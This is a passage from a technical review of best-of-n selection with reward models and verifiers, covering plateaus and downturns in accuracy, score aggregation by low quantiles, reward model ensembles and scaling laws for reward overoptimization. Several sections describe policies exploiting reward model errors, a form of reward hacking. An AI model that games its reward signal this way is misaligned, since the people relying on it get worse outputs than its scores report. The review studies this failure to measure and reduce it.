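A better verifier can bring accuracy close to pass@n, at least on some tasks. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given answer. As a verifier, this model scores each candidate by how probable the candidate's reasoning is, given the question and the candidate's final answer.

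Korman drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on the task, and kept only prompts with both correct and wrong answers, so a perfect selector would score 100%. On Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, the verifier picked a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. Even on prompts where most answers were wrong, it picked a correct one 92.9% of the time. The gains ended early, since stopping at the first answer above a score threshold gave 96.2% with an average of about four draws.

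This plateau is harmless because little accuracy is left to gain. But Countdown is unusually easy to verify, since a short program could check each expression perfectly. On GSM8K, the verifier picked a correct answer for 76.5% of 472 prompts and majority voting did so for 75.4%, a difference that Korman attributes to noise. Going from an average of about two draws to all 32 added only 1.8 points, less than the margin of error for 472 prompts.

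*AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that with a verifier trained to find subtle errors in a solution's reasoning, accuracy rose steadily from n = 32 to n = 128, especially on difficult benchmarks such as AIME 2024. A version with four billion parameters reached 53.3% on AIME 2024 at n = 128. That is 16 of 30 problems, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so the AIME 2024 results alone can't show whether the curve is still rising.

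*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among candidate answers. The model consistently beat majority voting, but training brought larger and more reliable gains in mathematics than in programming.

### Mathematics with 256 answers per problem

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns as well as plateaus. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (also written MATH500) and the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. Four reward models scored the same answers. The table gives the results when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. The third column shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one.

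| Test set | Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Fall by n = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Skywork 1B | 74.6% | 24 | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) |
| MATH-500 | Skywork 3B | 77.2% | 160 | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.2) |
| MATH-500 | Skywork Qwen3-4B | 81.2% | 256 | None |
| MATH-500 | Tulu-3 8B | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| GSM8K | Skywork 1B | 70.6% | 12 | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |
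| GSM8K | Skywork 3B | 73.1% | 12 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) |
| GSM8K | Skywork Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 24 | 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) |
| GSM8K | Tulu-3 8B | 72.6% | 16 | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these curves has a statistically supported downturn. Seven of the eight end slightly below their peak, but noise alone would produce such small falls. On GSM8K, drawing more than 12 to 24 samples did not help, and a fall of more than 1.7 points by n = 256 is unlikely given the intervals.

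Gui and colleagues scored the answers again without the questions. Of the eight new curves, only Tulu's on MATH-500 had a supported downturn, the six-point fall described in the first section. Tulu also ranked pairs poorly on GSM8K (56.9% correct), but accuracy there fell by only 0.2 points after its peak, so poor overall ranking was not enough to cause a downturn.

Missing information doesn't fully explain the MATH-500 failure either. Removing the question also changed the format, because the answer appeared as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. Two further tests kept the normal format. One replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question. The top-1% excess in the table is the accuracy of the top-scoring 1% of answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

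| What Tulu saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Top-1% excess, in points | Best n | Fall by n = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Omission note and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

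With the format intact, Tulu ranked answers almost as well without the question as with it, and the data did not support a downturn. The change of format therefore probably contributed to the failure. The grading may have contributed too. Gui and colleagues extracted each answer's final result from a box and compared it with the known one. In the failing condition, the top 1% of answers contained a box 2.6 percentage points less often than the rest, so some of those top answers may have been marked wrong because of their layout.

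### Failures in code generation

The second set of tests used answers from PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. Four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had written 32 answers per prompt for five tasks. Gui and colleagues paired each task with each of 13 reward models, for a total of 65 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32.

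The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. The intervals in the table come from a split-sample test, in which half of the prompts were used to choose a limit on n and the other half to measure how much accuracy that limit saved compared with n = 32.

| Reward model (on MBPP+) | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, in points | Best n | Fall by n = 32, in points | 95% interval from the split-sample test |
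|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.4 to 9.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.1 to 7.8 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 | 12.8 to 20.2 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 | 13.2 to 21.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 | 3.0 to 11.9 |

The results for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were the weakest, and neither remained significant after a correction for testing many combinations. Only Eurus-7B met the strict definition of a downturn, in which accuracy first rises and then falls by a statistically supported amount.

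The four reward models whose best n was 1 are also the four that ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. They usually scored wrong programs above correct ones, so drawing even a second sample made the results worse. Their errors extended well beyond the very highest scores, and an ordinary test of ranking accuracy would have revealed them.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points after its peak. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the tail excess was −12.7 points, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points after its peak. Each of the other five reward models also had a positive tail excess with some language models and a negative one with others. A limit on n that is safe for one reward model and language model may therefore be wrong for another pair,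 even on the same task.

The wrong programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function does. Gui and colleagues don't claim that the reward models were responding to these features.

The other four tasks showed no failures, but this is limited evidence of safety because, with only 32 answers per prompt, a fault confined to the top 1% of scores would have shown up only faintly. The count of six also depends somewhat on how the tail is defined. If the tail is the top two answers instead of the top four, a combination on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also turns negative. If it is the top eight, Eurus-7B turns slightly positive.

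### Predicting where more samples do harm

Gui and colleagues used the split-sample test to compare three warning signs: a low tail excess, low ranking accuracy, and a wide spread among the top scores. Each of the 65 combinations gave two trials, one for each half of the prompts. Limiting n clearly helped in nine of the 130 trials, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. The table shows how well each sign, measured on one half, predicted those nine cases on the other half. Average precision is higher when a predictor ranks the true cases first, and random guessing would score about 0.07.

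| Warning sign | Area under the ROC curve (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Wide spread of top scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

Tail excess was not clearly better than ranking accuracy, because the interval for the difference in area, from −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero. Both areas also look more impressive than they are, because eight of the nine cases came from MBPP+, and a rule that flagged every MBPP+ trial would have an area of about 0.87. These data are not enough to tell how well either sign would find a harmful combination within a task that is usually safe.

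The spread of the top scores did no better than chance. But it is only one measure of shape, and Gui and colleagues could not run Hsu and colleagues' method on these pools because the scores had no natural ceiling. They also tested whether limiting n would prevent harm, not where a harmless curve flattens.

The ROC result is more informative for that second question. The height of the plateau depends on the success rate and on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Neither can be determined from the shape of the scores alone. Both require answers already marked as correct or wrong, as did the two warning signs that worked. With such answers, one can also plot accuracy against n directly, up to the size of the pool.

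## Aggregating scores by a low quantile

Low-quantile aggregation is another way to guard against a faulty high score, and it needs no marked answers. It summarises several scores for each answer by a low value, such as the minimum or the 10th percentile, instead of the mean. An answer then has to do well on nearly every score to rank first, so one inflated score isn't enough.

Researchers do this with three different sets of scores:

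- the scores that one reward model gives to the steps of a single solution;
- the scores that several reward models give to the same answer;
- one reward model's results in different task domains.

Aggregating scores over steps or reward models changes which answer best-of-n returns, while aggregating over domains helps a developer choose the reward model.

Suppose a reward model scores each step of two ten-step solutions between 0 and 1. Solution A has nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.20. Solution B has ten steps at 0.85.

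| Rule | A | B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.85 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.813 | 0.85 | B |
| Product | 0.126 | 0.197 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.85 | B |

B is the better choice if the 0.20 marks a real mistake, but A probably is if the reward model misjudged a valid step. A single low score also sharply lowers the product of the step scores, though the product isn't a quantile. The product also falls as the number of steps grows, since ten steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and twenty have 0.36. The geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases, and *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) adopts it as a milder alternative to the minimum.

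### Several scorers for one answer

The case for a low quantile is clearest when several reward models score the same answer and their errors are independent and heavy-tailed. Suppose each of k scorers reports true quality plus an error, and each error exceeds a high level t with probability of about Ct^(−ν). The lowest score is then true quality plus the lowest error. That error exceeds t only if all k errors do, so

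Pr(lowest error > t) ≈ (Ct^(−ν))^k = C^k t^(−kν).

Taking the lowest of k scores raises the tail index from ν to kν. The median of three scores has an error above t only if at least two of the three errors exceed t. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3C²t^(−2ν) and the index is 2ν. In general, the jth lowest of k scores has index (k − j + 1)ν.

Averaging k scorers does not change the tail index, because a single error of size kt raises the mean by t. This happens with probability of about k × C(kt)^(−ν), or k^(1−ν) × Ct^(−ν). With three scorers and ν = 3, extreme errors are a ninth as common as with one scorer. At large n, best-of-n with the mean therefore behaves like best-of-n with a single scorer and a ninth as many samples.

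The earlier Student-t example, where 30% of answers were correct and the errors had a tail index of 3, shows how much the index matters. With three independent scorers of this kind, the accuracy of best-of-n is:

| n | One scorer | Median of three | Minimum of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 16 | 53% | 73% | 79% |
| 64 | 48% | 74% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 31% | 42% | 73% |

With one scorer, accuracy is already falling by n = 64. With the minimum of three scores, it peaks at just over 90% around n = 300. But the minimum still has a power-law tail, now with index 9, so accuracy must eventually return to 30%. Some of the improvement at small n comes from having three scores per answer, and taking their mean would provide part of it.

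The mean is the better choice when errors are light-tailed. If the errors are normal, independent and equally variable, the mean contains all the information in the scores about quality. Averaging three such scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.58, while taking the minimum reduces it only to 0.75. With the minimum, a single low score can also rule out a good answer, so it is a poor choice when scorers often underrate answers.

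The derivation depends most on the assumption that errors are independent. If every scorer's error consists of a shared part and a separate part, the shared part passes through the minimum unchanged. Suppose each of three scorers wrongly gives top scores to 1% of answers. If these faults are independent, all three scorers share a fault on one answer in a million. If a tenth of each scorer's faults are common to all three, they share one on about one answer in a thousand. By the 1/δ rule from earlier, the faults then start to matter at around a thousand samples rather than a million.

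Reward models trained on similar preference data, or built from the same language model, probably share many faults. The polished-looking wrong programs that six reward models favored on MBPP+ may be an example. If all six gave those programs high scores because of the polish, taking the minimum of the scores would not have helped much.

Reward models' scores also need a common scale before taking their minimum. On MATH answers by Llama-3-8B, RAMO's average scores were roughly eight to ten points below those of Skywork's 8B model. The minimum of the two scores is therefore nearly always RAMO's, and Skywork's model would hardly affect the choice. One possible common scale is each answer's rank among the candidates for its prompt.

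### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and using their combined scores to train a language model. It describes three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (called worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. It does not count the mean as a cautious rule, because the language model can still exploit a single reward model that overrates an answer.

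The argument for using the lowest score is that training won't over-optimize as long as at least one scorer does not overestimate the true reward. This has to hold for every answer the search can reach, which becomes less likely as n grows. In the Student-t example, all three scorers overrate about one answer in 3,000 by more than two points. A set of 64 samples contains such an answer about 2% of the time, and a set of 3,000 about 64% of the time.

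The disagreement rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. If two scorers agree and a third overrates the answer by t, the mean rises by t/3 and the variance by 2t²/9. The net effect is

t/3 − 2λt²/9,

which is never more than 1/(8λ), however large the error. With λ = 0.1, a single faulty scorer can add at most 1.25 points, and an error of more than 15 points lowers the combined score. A small λ still lets moderate errors through. Scores of 1, 1 and 10 combine to 2.2, which beats three scores of 2. The penalty also applies when one scorer is much too harsh, and it does nothing about errors that all the scorers share.

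*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects to the extra memory and computation that ensembles need, and seeks a way to estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. In best-of-n, every additional scorer has to score all n answers. A fair test would therefore compare three scorers and n answers with one scorer and a larger n, using the same total compute. If one scorer's accuracy has already begun to fall, as in the table at n = 64, more samples lower it further, and the extra scorers are the better use of the compute.

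How far a real ensemble moves the plateau or the peak depends on how much error its members share. This shared error has to be measured, because the tail calculation takes it as an input. The fixed-pool method from the first section would work well here, because the same pool of answers could be used for every aggregation rule and every n.

### Steps of one solution

The evidence on step scores is more direct and less favorable to low quantiles. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of combining the scores of a solution's steps. It used solutions from Google's PaLM 2 models to tasks from GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (a set of entry-level Python problems).

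Rules that emphasize high scores did best, including the maximum and the sum of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The minimum and the product did much worse. They were more accurate than using no verifier but less accurate than a verifier trained only on complete solutions.

This seems to contradict earlier work on human-labeled steps. According to Wang and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on solutions in which people had marked the first incorrect step, and found that the minimum and the product worked equally well. The two results probably differ because the step scores mean different things.

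With human labels, a low score is supposed to mean the step is wrong, and one wrong step is usually enough to ruin a solution. Wang and colleagues produced their labels automatically. For each partial solution, a language model wrote several completions, and the label was the share that reached the correct answer. A valid step therefore gets a low label if the model often goes wrong afterwards. The steps of a correct solution to a hard problem might have labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.12, even though the solution contains no mistake.

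Multiplying such labels also counts the same doubt several times. Each label already estimates whether the rest of the solution will succeed, so every earlier label includes the doubt about the last steps.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the labels. A "soft" label is the share of completions that succeed. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it tends to overrate steps instead of underrating them. They trained verifiers on both kinds of label with three language models of seven billion parameters: Llemma, and versions of Llemma and Mistral trained further on the MetaMath dataset. The accuracies on GSM8K were:

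| Labels | Rule | Llemma | MetaMath Llemma | MetaMath Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Maximum | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft | Minimum | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard | Maximum | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard | Minimum | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

The maximum scored 2.3 to 3.5 points higher than the minimum with soft labels, but 1.1 to 2.2 points lower with hard labels. These gaps are small for a test of this size, but the order reversed with all three models. A low quantile therefore helps when step scores tend to be too high, and a high quantile when they tend to be too low.

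Taking the maximum worked partly because the verifiers gave early steps lower scores. The maximum therefore usually came from a late step, even though a wrong solution can begin with several good steps. Including the early steps hardly changed the results. Early scores are also the noisiest, since it is hard to tell from the first line whether a solution will succeed. All the candidates for a prompt start from the same problem, so when their lowest scores fall on early steps, differences between their minimums may be little more than noise.

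Leaving out the early steps helped other rules as well. On MBPP, summing the log-odds over all steps gave 54.2% accuracy, and summing over only the last three gave 57.8%. The verifier trained on complete solutions gave 56.8%. With 500 test problems, only the modest 3.6-point gap between the two sums is large enough to be of much interest.

Wang and colleagues also varied n from 2 to 128 and saw accuracy start to decline at high n for several verifiers. They suggest that a few incorrect solutions scored even higher than the correct ones, as in the competition between upper tails described earlier. Taking the maximum over steps could make this worse, because a single inflated step score is enough to raise a solution's score. Their results show which rule was more accurate, but they don't give a separate stopping point for each rule, so we can't tell whether the choice of rule moved the plateau.

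### Step scores in voting and search

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the product, minimum and mean of step scores in methods that vote over solutions or guide how they are written. Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct wrote the solutions, and a seven-billion-parameter verifier scored the steps. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of questions on mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

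| Method | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote over 25 solutions | 59.4% | 61.1% | 56.9% |
| Weighted vote over 25 deliberately varied solutions | 60.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| Beam search | 46.0% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Beam search, then majority vote | 57.0% | 57.4% | 56.6% |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1% | 61.7% | 63.3% |

Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Verifier-guided self-consistency, which Fadeeva and colleagues propose, accepts each new step with a probability that depends on its score, then takes a majority vote over the finished solutions.

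They conclude that the choice of rule has only a small effect on average accuracy. This holds for beam search, where the three rules are within a point of one another. In the ordinary weighted vote, however, the minimum beats the mean by 4.2 points, a larger gain than many changes of method achieve. Part of that lead comes from a set of only 100 logic puzzles, which counts as much in the average as a set of 675 mathematics problems. Without the puzzles, the product and the minimum tie at about 60%, and the mean is still three points lower.

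The mean probably does badly in voting because it hardly separates sound solutions from flawed ones. In the example at the start of this section, solution A would get a vote of 0.875 and solution B one of 0.85, so a clear mistake in A would not bring its vote below B's. Nearly equal votes amount to a plain majority vote, which scored 56.2% over 25 solutions, only 0.7 points below the vote weighted by the mean.

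The product was a natural default for this verifier because each step score estimates the chance that the step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. If the estimates are accurate, their product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. Wang and colleagues' soft labels don't estimate this conditional chance, which is why multiplying the scores can work in one study and fail in the other.

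None of the methods in the table is plain best-of-n. In a vote, a solution with an inflated score can add at most one full vote, but best-of-n can select it on that score alone. A rule that makes little difference in voting could therefore make much more difference in best-of-n at large n. Fadeeva and colleagues compared the rules at a fixed number of solutions, so the table can't show where accuracy levels off under each one.

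### A reward model's weakest domain

A developer choosing between reward models faces a similar question about averages, because one model may be slightly better overall but very poor at a particular kind of task. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined this with Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark whose answer pools Gui and colleagues later audited.

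PPE has two parts. The preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. PPE measures how often a reward model agrees with these votes, overall and in categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics.

The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, and each prompt has 32 answers. Frick and colleagues generally removed prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. This makes the test efficient but removes the hardest problems, where a large n can help most. Even if only four of a prompt's 32 answers are correct, pass@16 is already 95%.

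PPE measures each reward model's best-of-n accuracy from n = 1 to 32 and reports the highest accuracy, the accuracy at n = 32, and an error. The error is the squared difference between the correctness of the selected answer and that of the best available one, averaged over all n. Correctness is either 0 or 1, so squaring has no effect and the error is the average gap between pass@n and the accuracy of the selected answer. The average gap was 9 points for Athene-RM-70B on answers by Gemma-2-9B and 32 points for Starling-RM-7B on answers by Claude 3 Haiku.

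Averaged over the five benchmarks, the drop from the highest accuracy to the accuracy at n = 32 ranged from 1.6 to 10.8 points across the 52 combinations of 13 reward models and four language models. Part of this drop may be chance rather than a real downturn, because the peak in PPE is simply the highest point on the observed curve. Gui and colleagues' audit allowed for this.

To see which measurements predict useful training, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trained the corresponding copy to prefer the top-scoring answer, which is the best-of-16 selection, to another answer whose rank was chosen at random. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

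Frick and colleagues standardized the reward models' results in six preference categories, summarized each model by a quantile of its six results, and correlated that summary with the Arena ratings. For almost every measure, a lower quantile gave a higher correlation. The correlation for agreement with human votes peaked at 0.80, at a quantile near the bottom of the range. They suggest that a language model can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

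They report this result only for the preference categories, but their published accuracies allow the same calculation for the five verifiable benchmarks. The table gives the correlations with the Arena ratings after each category is standardized over the nine reward models.

| Summary of a reward model's results | Six preference categories | Five verifiable benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.76 | 0.30 |
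| Second lowest | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Highest | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The order is reversed on the verifiable benchmarks, so low quantiles have no advantage there. Neither column is strong evidence. With only nine models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The accuracies for the verifiable benchmarks are also rounded to whole percentages. The experiment covers only one base model and one training method, and Frick and colleagues warn that other methods may place different demands on a reward model.

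The two columns can disagree, as they do for InternLM2-7B. It ranked only 44% of pairs correctly on MBPP-Plus (PPE's name for MBPP+), the worst result of the nine, yet the language model trained with it came third in the Arena. This weakness may have mattered little there because most of the training prompts came from Arena users, none came from MBPP-Plus, and the voters were judging general conversation.

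Gui and colleagues' tests on MBPP+ showed that the same weakness was disastrous for best-of-n on programming problems. A developer who judged reward models by their weakest verifiable domain would have rejected this model, which would have been the right decision for programming.

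## Where gains level off on human-preference benchmarks

Preference benchmarks have no answer key, so a curve of quality against n depends on the judge and the answers used for comparison. Most report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested answer to an opponent's.

### What a win rate can show

The simplest opponent for best-of-n is one fresh answer from the same language model. Suppose the judge and the selector (the reward model that picks the answer) rank all answers identically, without ties. The fresh answer then wins only if it is the best of all n + 1 answers, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate of best-of-n is therefore

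n/(n + 1),

whatever the tail of the scores. If the judge ranks answers consistently, no selector can do better than this.

The table compares this win rate with three other measurements, assuming the judge's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second column of win rates is for a selector whose scores correlate with the judge's at only 0.5. The stronger model's answers have the same spread but score two points higher on average.

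| n | Against a fresh answer, full agreement | Against a fresh answer, correlation 0.5 | Against the stronger model, full agreement | Average judge score, full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 8% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 21% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94% | 74% | 42% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98% | 81% | 62% | 2.34 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 85% | 78% | 2.83 |

With full agreement, going from 16 samples to 256 adds less than 6 points to the win rate against a fresh answer from the base model, but 36 points to the win rate against the stronger model. The selected answers are the same in both comparisons, so a flat win rate against the base model may only mean that the rate is already close to 100%.

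This explanation works only when the win rate against a fresh answer is near its ceiling of n/(n + 1). If the win rate levels off at 75% when the ceiling is 98%, the selector and the judge must disagree about the top-scoring answers.

The average judge score has no ceiling of this kind, but it depends on the judge's scale. If the judge's scores are heavy-tailed, a few extreme scores can raise the average while most selected answers get no better.

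### A reference model in place of people

Human verdicts on thousands of answers per prompt would cost too much to collect, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with six billion parameters as the judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This judge labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train selectors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers.

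They measured how far best-of-n moves from the base model by d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n), the square root of the KL divergence. The judge's average score, relative to a single answer, followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the selector. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a real prediction.

The formula peaks at d = α/(2β). Solving the KL formula for n gives the number of samples needed to reach that peak and the number needed to reach 90% of the peak gain.

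| d at the peak | n at the peak | n for 90% of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 | 7 |
| 2.0 | 150 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 50 |
| 3.0 | 22,000 | 180 |

These values are calculated from the formula, not measured. Gao and colleagues plot the measured peaks but don't list n for them. Still, the table shows why reported peaks could differ so much. Doubling d at the peak multiplies n by almost 900, so a modest improvement in the selector can move the peak from tens of samples to thousands. The curve is also very flat near the top, so a test with a few hundred prompts could easily show a plateau that starts at a tenth of the peak n or less.

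β fell smoothly as the selectors grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. More training data also raised judge scores, but less regularly, and selectors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection but left the peak at almost the same divergence, and therefore almost the same n. Gui and colleagues found much larger differences between language models on MBPP+, perhaps because their four models came from different developers, while OpenAI's two came from the same family and had the same kind of training.

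At large n, the selectors' own scores appeared to grow roughly in proportion to d. A normal tail would produce this growth, because the highest of n normal draws is about √(2 ln n), or roughly √2 times d. With an exponential tail, the highest score would grow with d² instead. The match to a normal tail is loose, since a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well, but it suggests that the judge's score can fall when the selector's scores have a fairly light tail. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the selector's training data, such as very long ones, rather than to independent errors.

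### How training data limits the gain

In the 2026 preprint *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias repeat this design with newer models and 8,192 answers per prompt. They ask how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the selector.

They start from a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain over a random answer is at most

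σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. The second term in the minimum comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other answer. Even a perfect learner is therefore choosing among about 2pM answers that it knows something about, and the highest of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

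Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the useful n grows in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. The result doesn't give a stopping point for any particular reward model, because p is a stylized quantity that nobody can measure directly from a dataset.

Their proof also helps explain when a plateau becomes a downturn. If the selector scores each answer by its expected quality given the training data, the average quality of the selected answers equals their average score, which can't fall as n grows. Quality then levels off because the selector has no more information with which to pick better answers. Quality can fall only if the scores are wrong on average, with the highest scores overstating quality by a growing amount.

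Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the answers, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia judged them. The selectors had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. For each selector, Aouad and colleagues found the n with the highest average judge score on 128 new prompts. With the smallest selector, this peak score was nearly linear in √ln M (R² = 0.992), but ln M fit almost as well (0.990). With the two larger selectors and noiseless labels, statistical tests favored √ln M.

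Progress is slow under either form. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. The main results give the height of each peak but not the n at which it occurs, so they show how much the best result improves with more data, but not how far the stopping point moves.

### The decline on AlpacaFarm

In both of these studies, the selectors were trained on the judge's verdicts. Hsu and colleagues instead used a judge that played no part in training the selector. A version of Pythia-1.4B trained on AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, generated 12,600 answers to each of the 805 everyday instructions in AlpacaFarm's test set. Llama-RM, a reward model with three billion parameters, selected among these answers, and Alpaca-RM, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, judged the selected answers.

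Hsu and colleagues varied n from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two. With plain best-of-n, the judge's average score rose at first and later fell, while the selector's score kept rising. They report the same eventual decline with their other selectors. They show the turning points only in plots of the judge's score against the selector's, where larger markers indicate larger n.

The size of the fall needs some caution. The results are averages over ten random trials from the same pool of answers, which removes noise from the choice of answers but not from the choice of prompts. The first section's standard for a downturn also requires an interval for the drop from the peak to the largest n.

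The tail estimates from this experiment do not fit well with the idea that the selector's tail determines when to stop. On AlpacaFarm, Hsu and colleagues set the dividing line between light and heavy tails at κ = 0.1, the value for the median prompt. If κ is 0.1, the selector scores a single answer at about 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores the best of 1,024 answers, the largest n they tried, at about 0.52, which is still far from the ceiling. Their theory favors aggressive selection when κ is small, but average quality under the judge had already begun to fall by that n. Quality could still have kept rising on some prompts.

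*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which a language model with 270 million parameters wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for human preference. Best-of-n became less reliable on hard prompts as n grew. Because a sentiment classifier is a narrow substitute for a human reader, the result is weak evidence about chat assistants.

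### AlpacaEval and the missing curves

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few best-of-n curves on a widely used preference benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer from GPT-4-Turbo. The reference answers are strong enough that the n/(n + 1) ceiling doesn't apply. The metric is a win rate adjusted for differences in length.

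Song and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used two reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX, to select among them. They also ran an "oracle" that picked the best answer according to the benchmark itself. They repeated this on three benchmarks with checkable answers, which allows a rare comparison of the two kinds of task with the same language model and selectors. The last column shows the share of the oracle's gain over a single answer that each reward model achieved.

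| Benchmark | n | Single answer | Two reward models | Oracle | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16 | 29.2% | 30.0%, 31.2% | 41.2% | 7%, 17% |
| MMLU-Redux | 32 | 50.7% | 63.1%, 63.9% | 90.3% | 31%, 33% |
| HumanEval | 128 | 31.8% | 60.4%, 62.2% | 92.1% | 47%, 50% |
| GSM8K | 128 | 64.4% | 84.2%, 85.7% | 98.3% | 58%, 63% |

The reward models captured far less of the available gain on AlpacaEval than on the other benchmarks. Part of this difference is artificial, because the AlpacaEval oracle picks the answer with the most favorable of 16 noisy verdicts, so its score of 41.2% overstates how good its choices are. Lucky guesses also raise the oracle's score on MMLU-Redux, where the questions are multiple choice.

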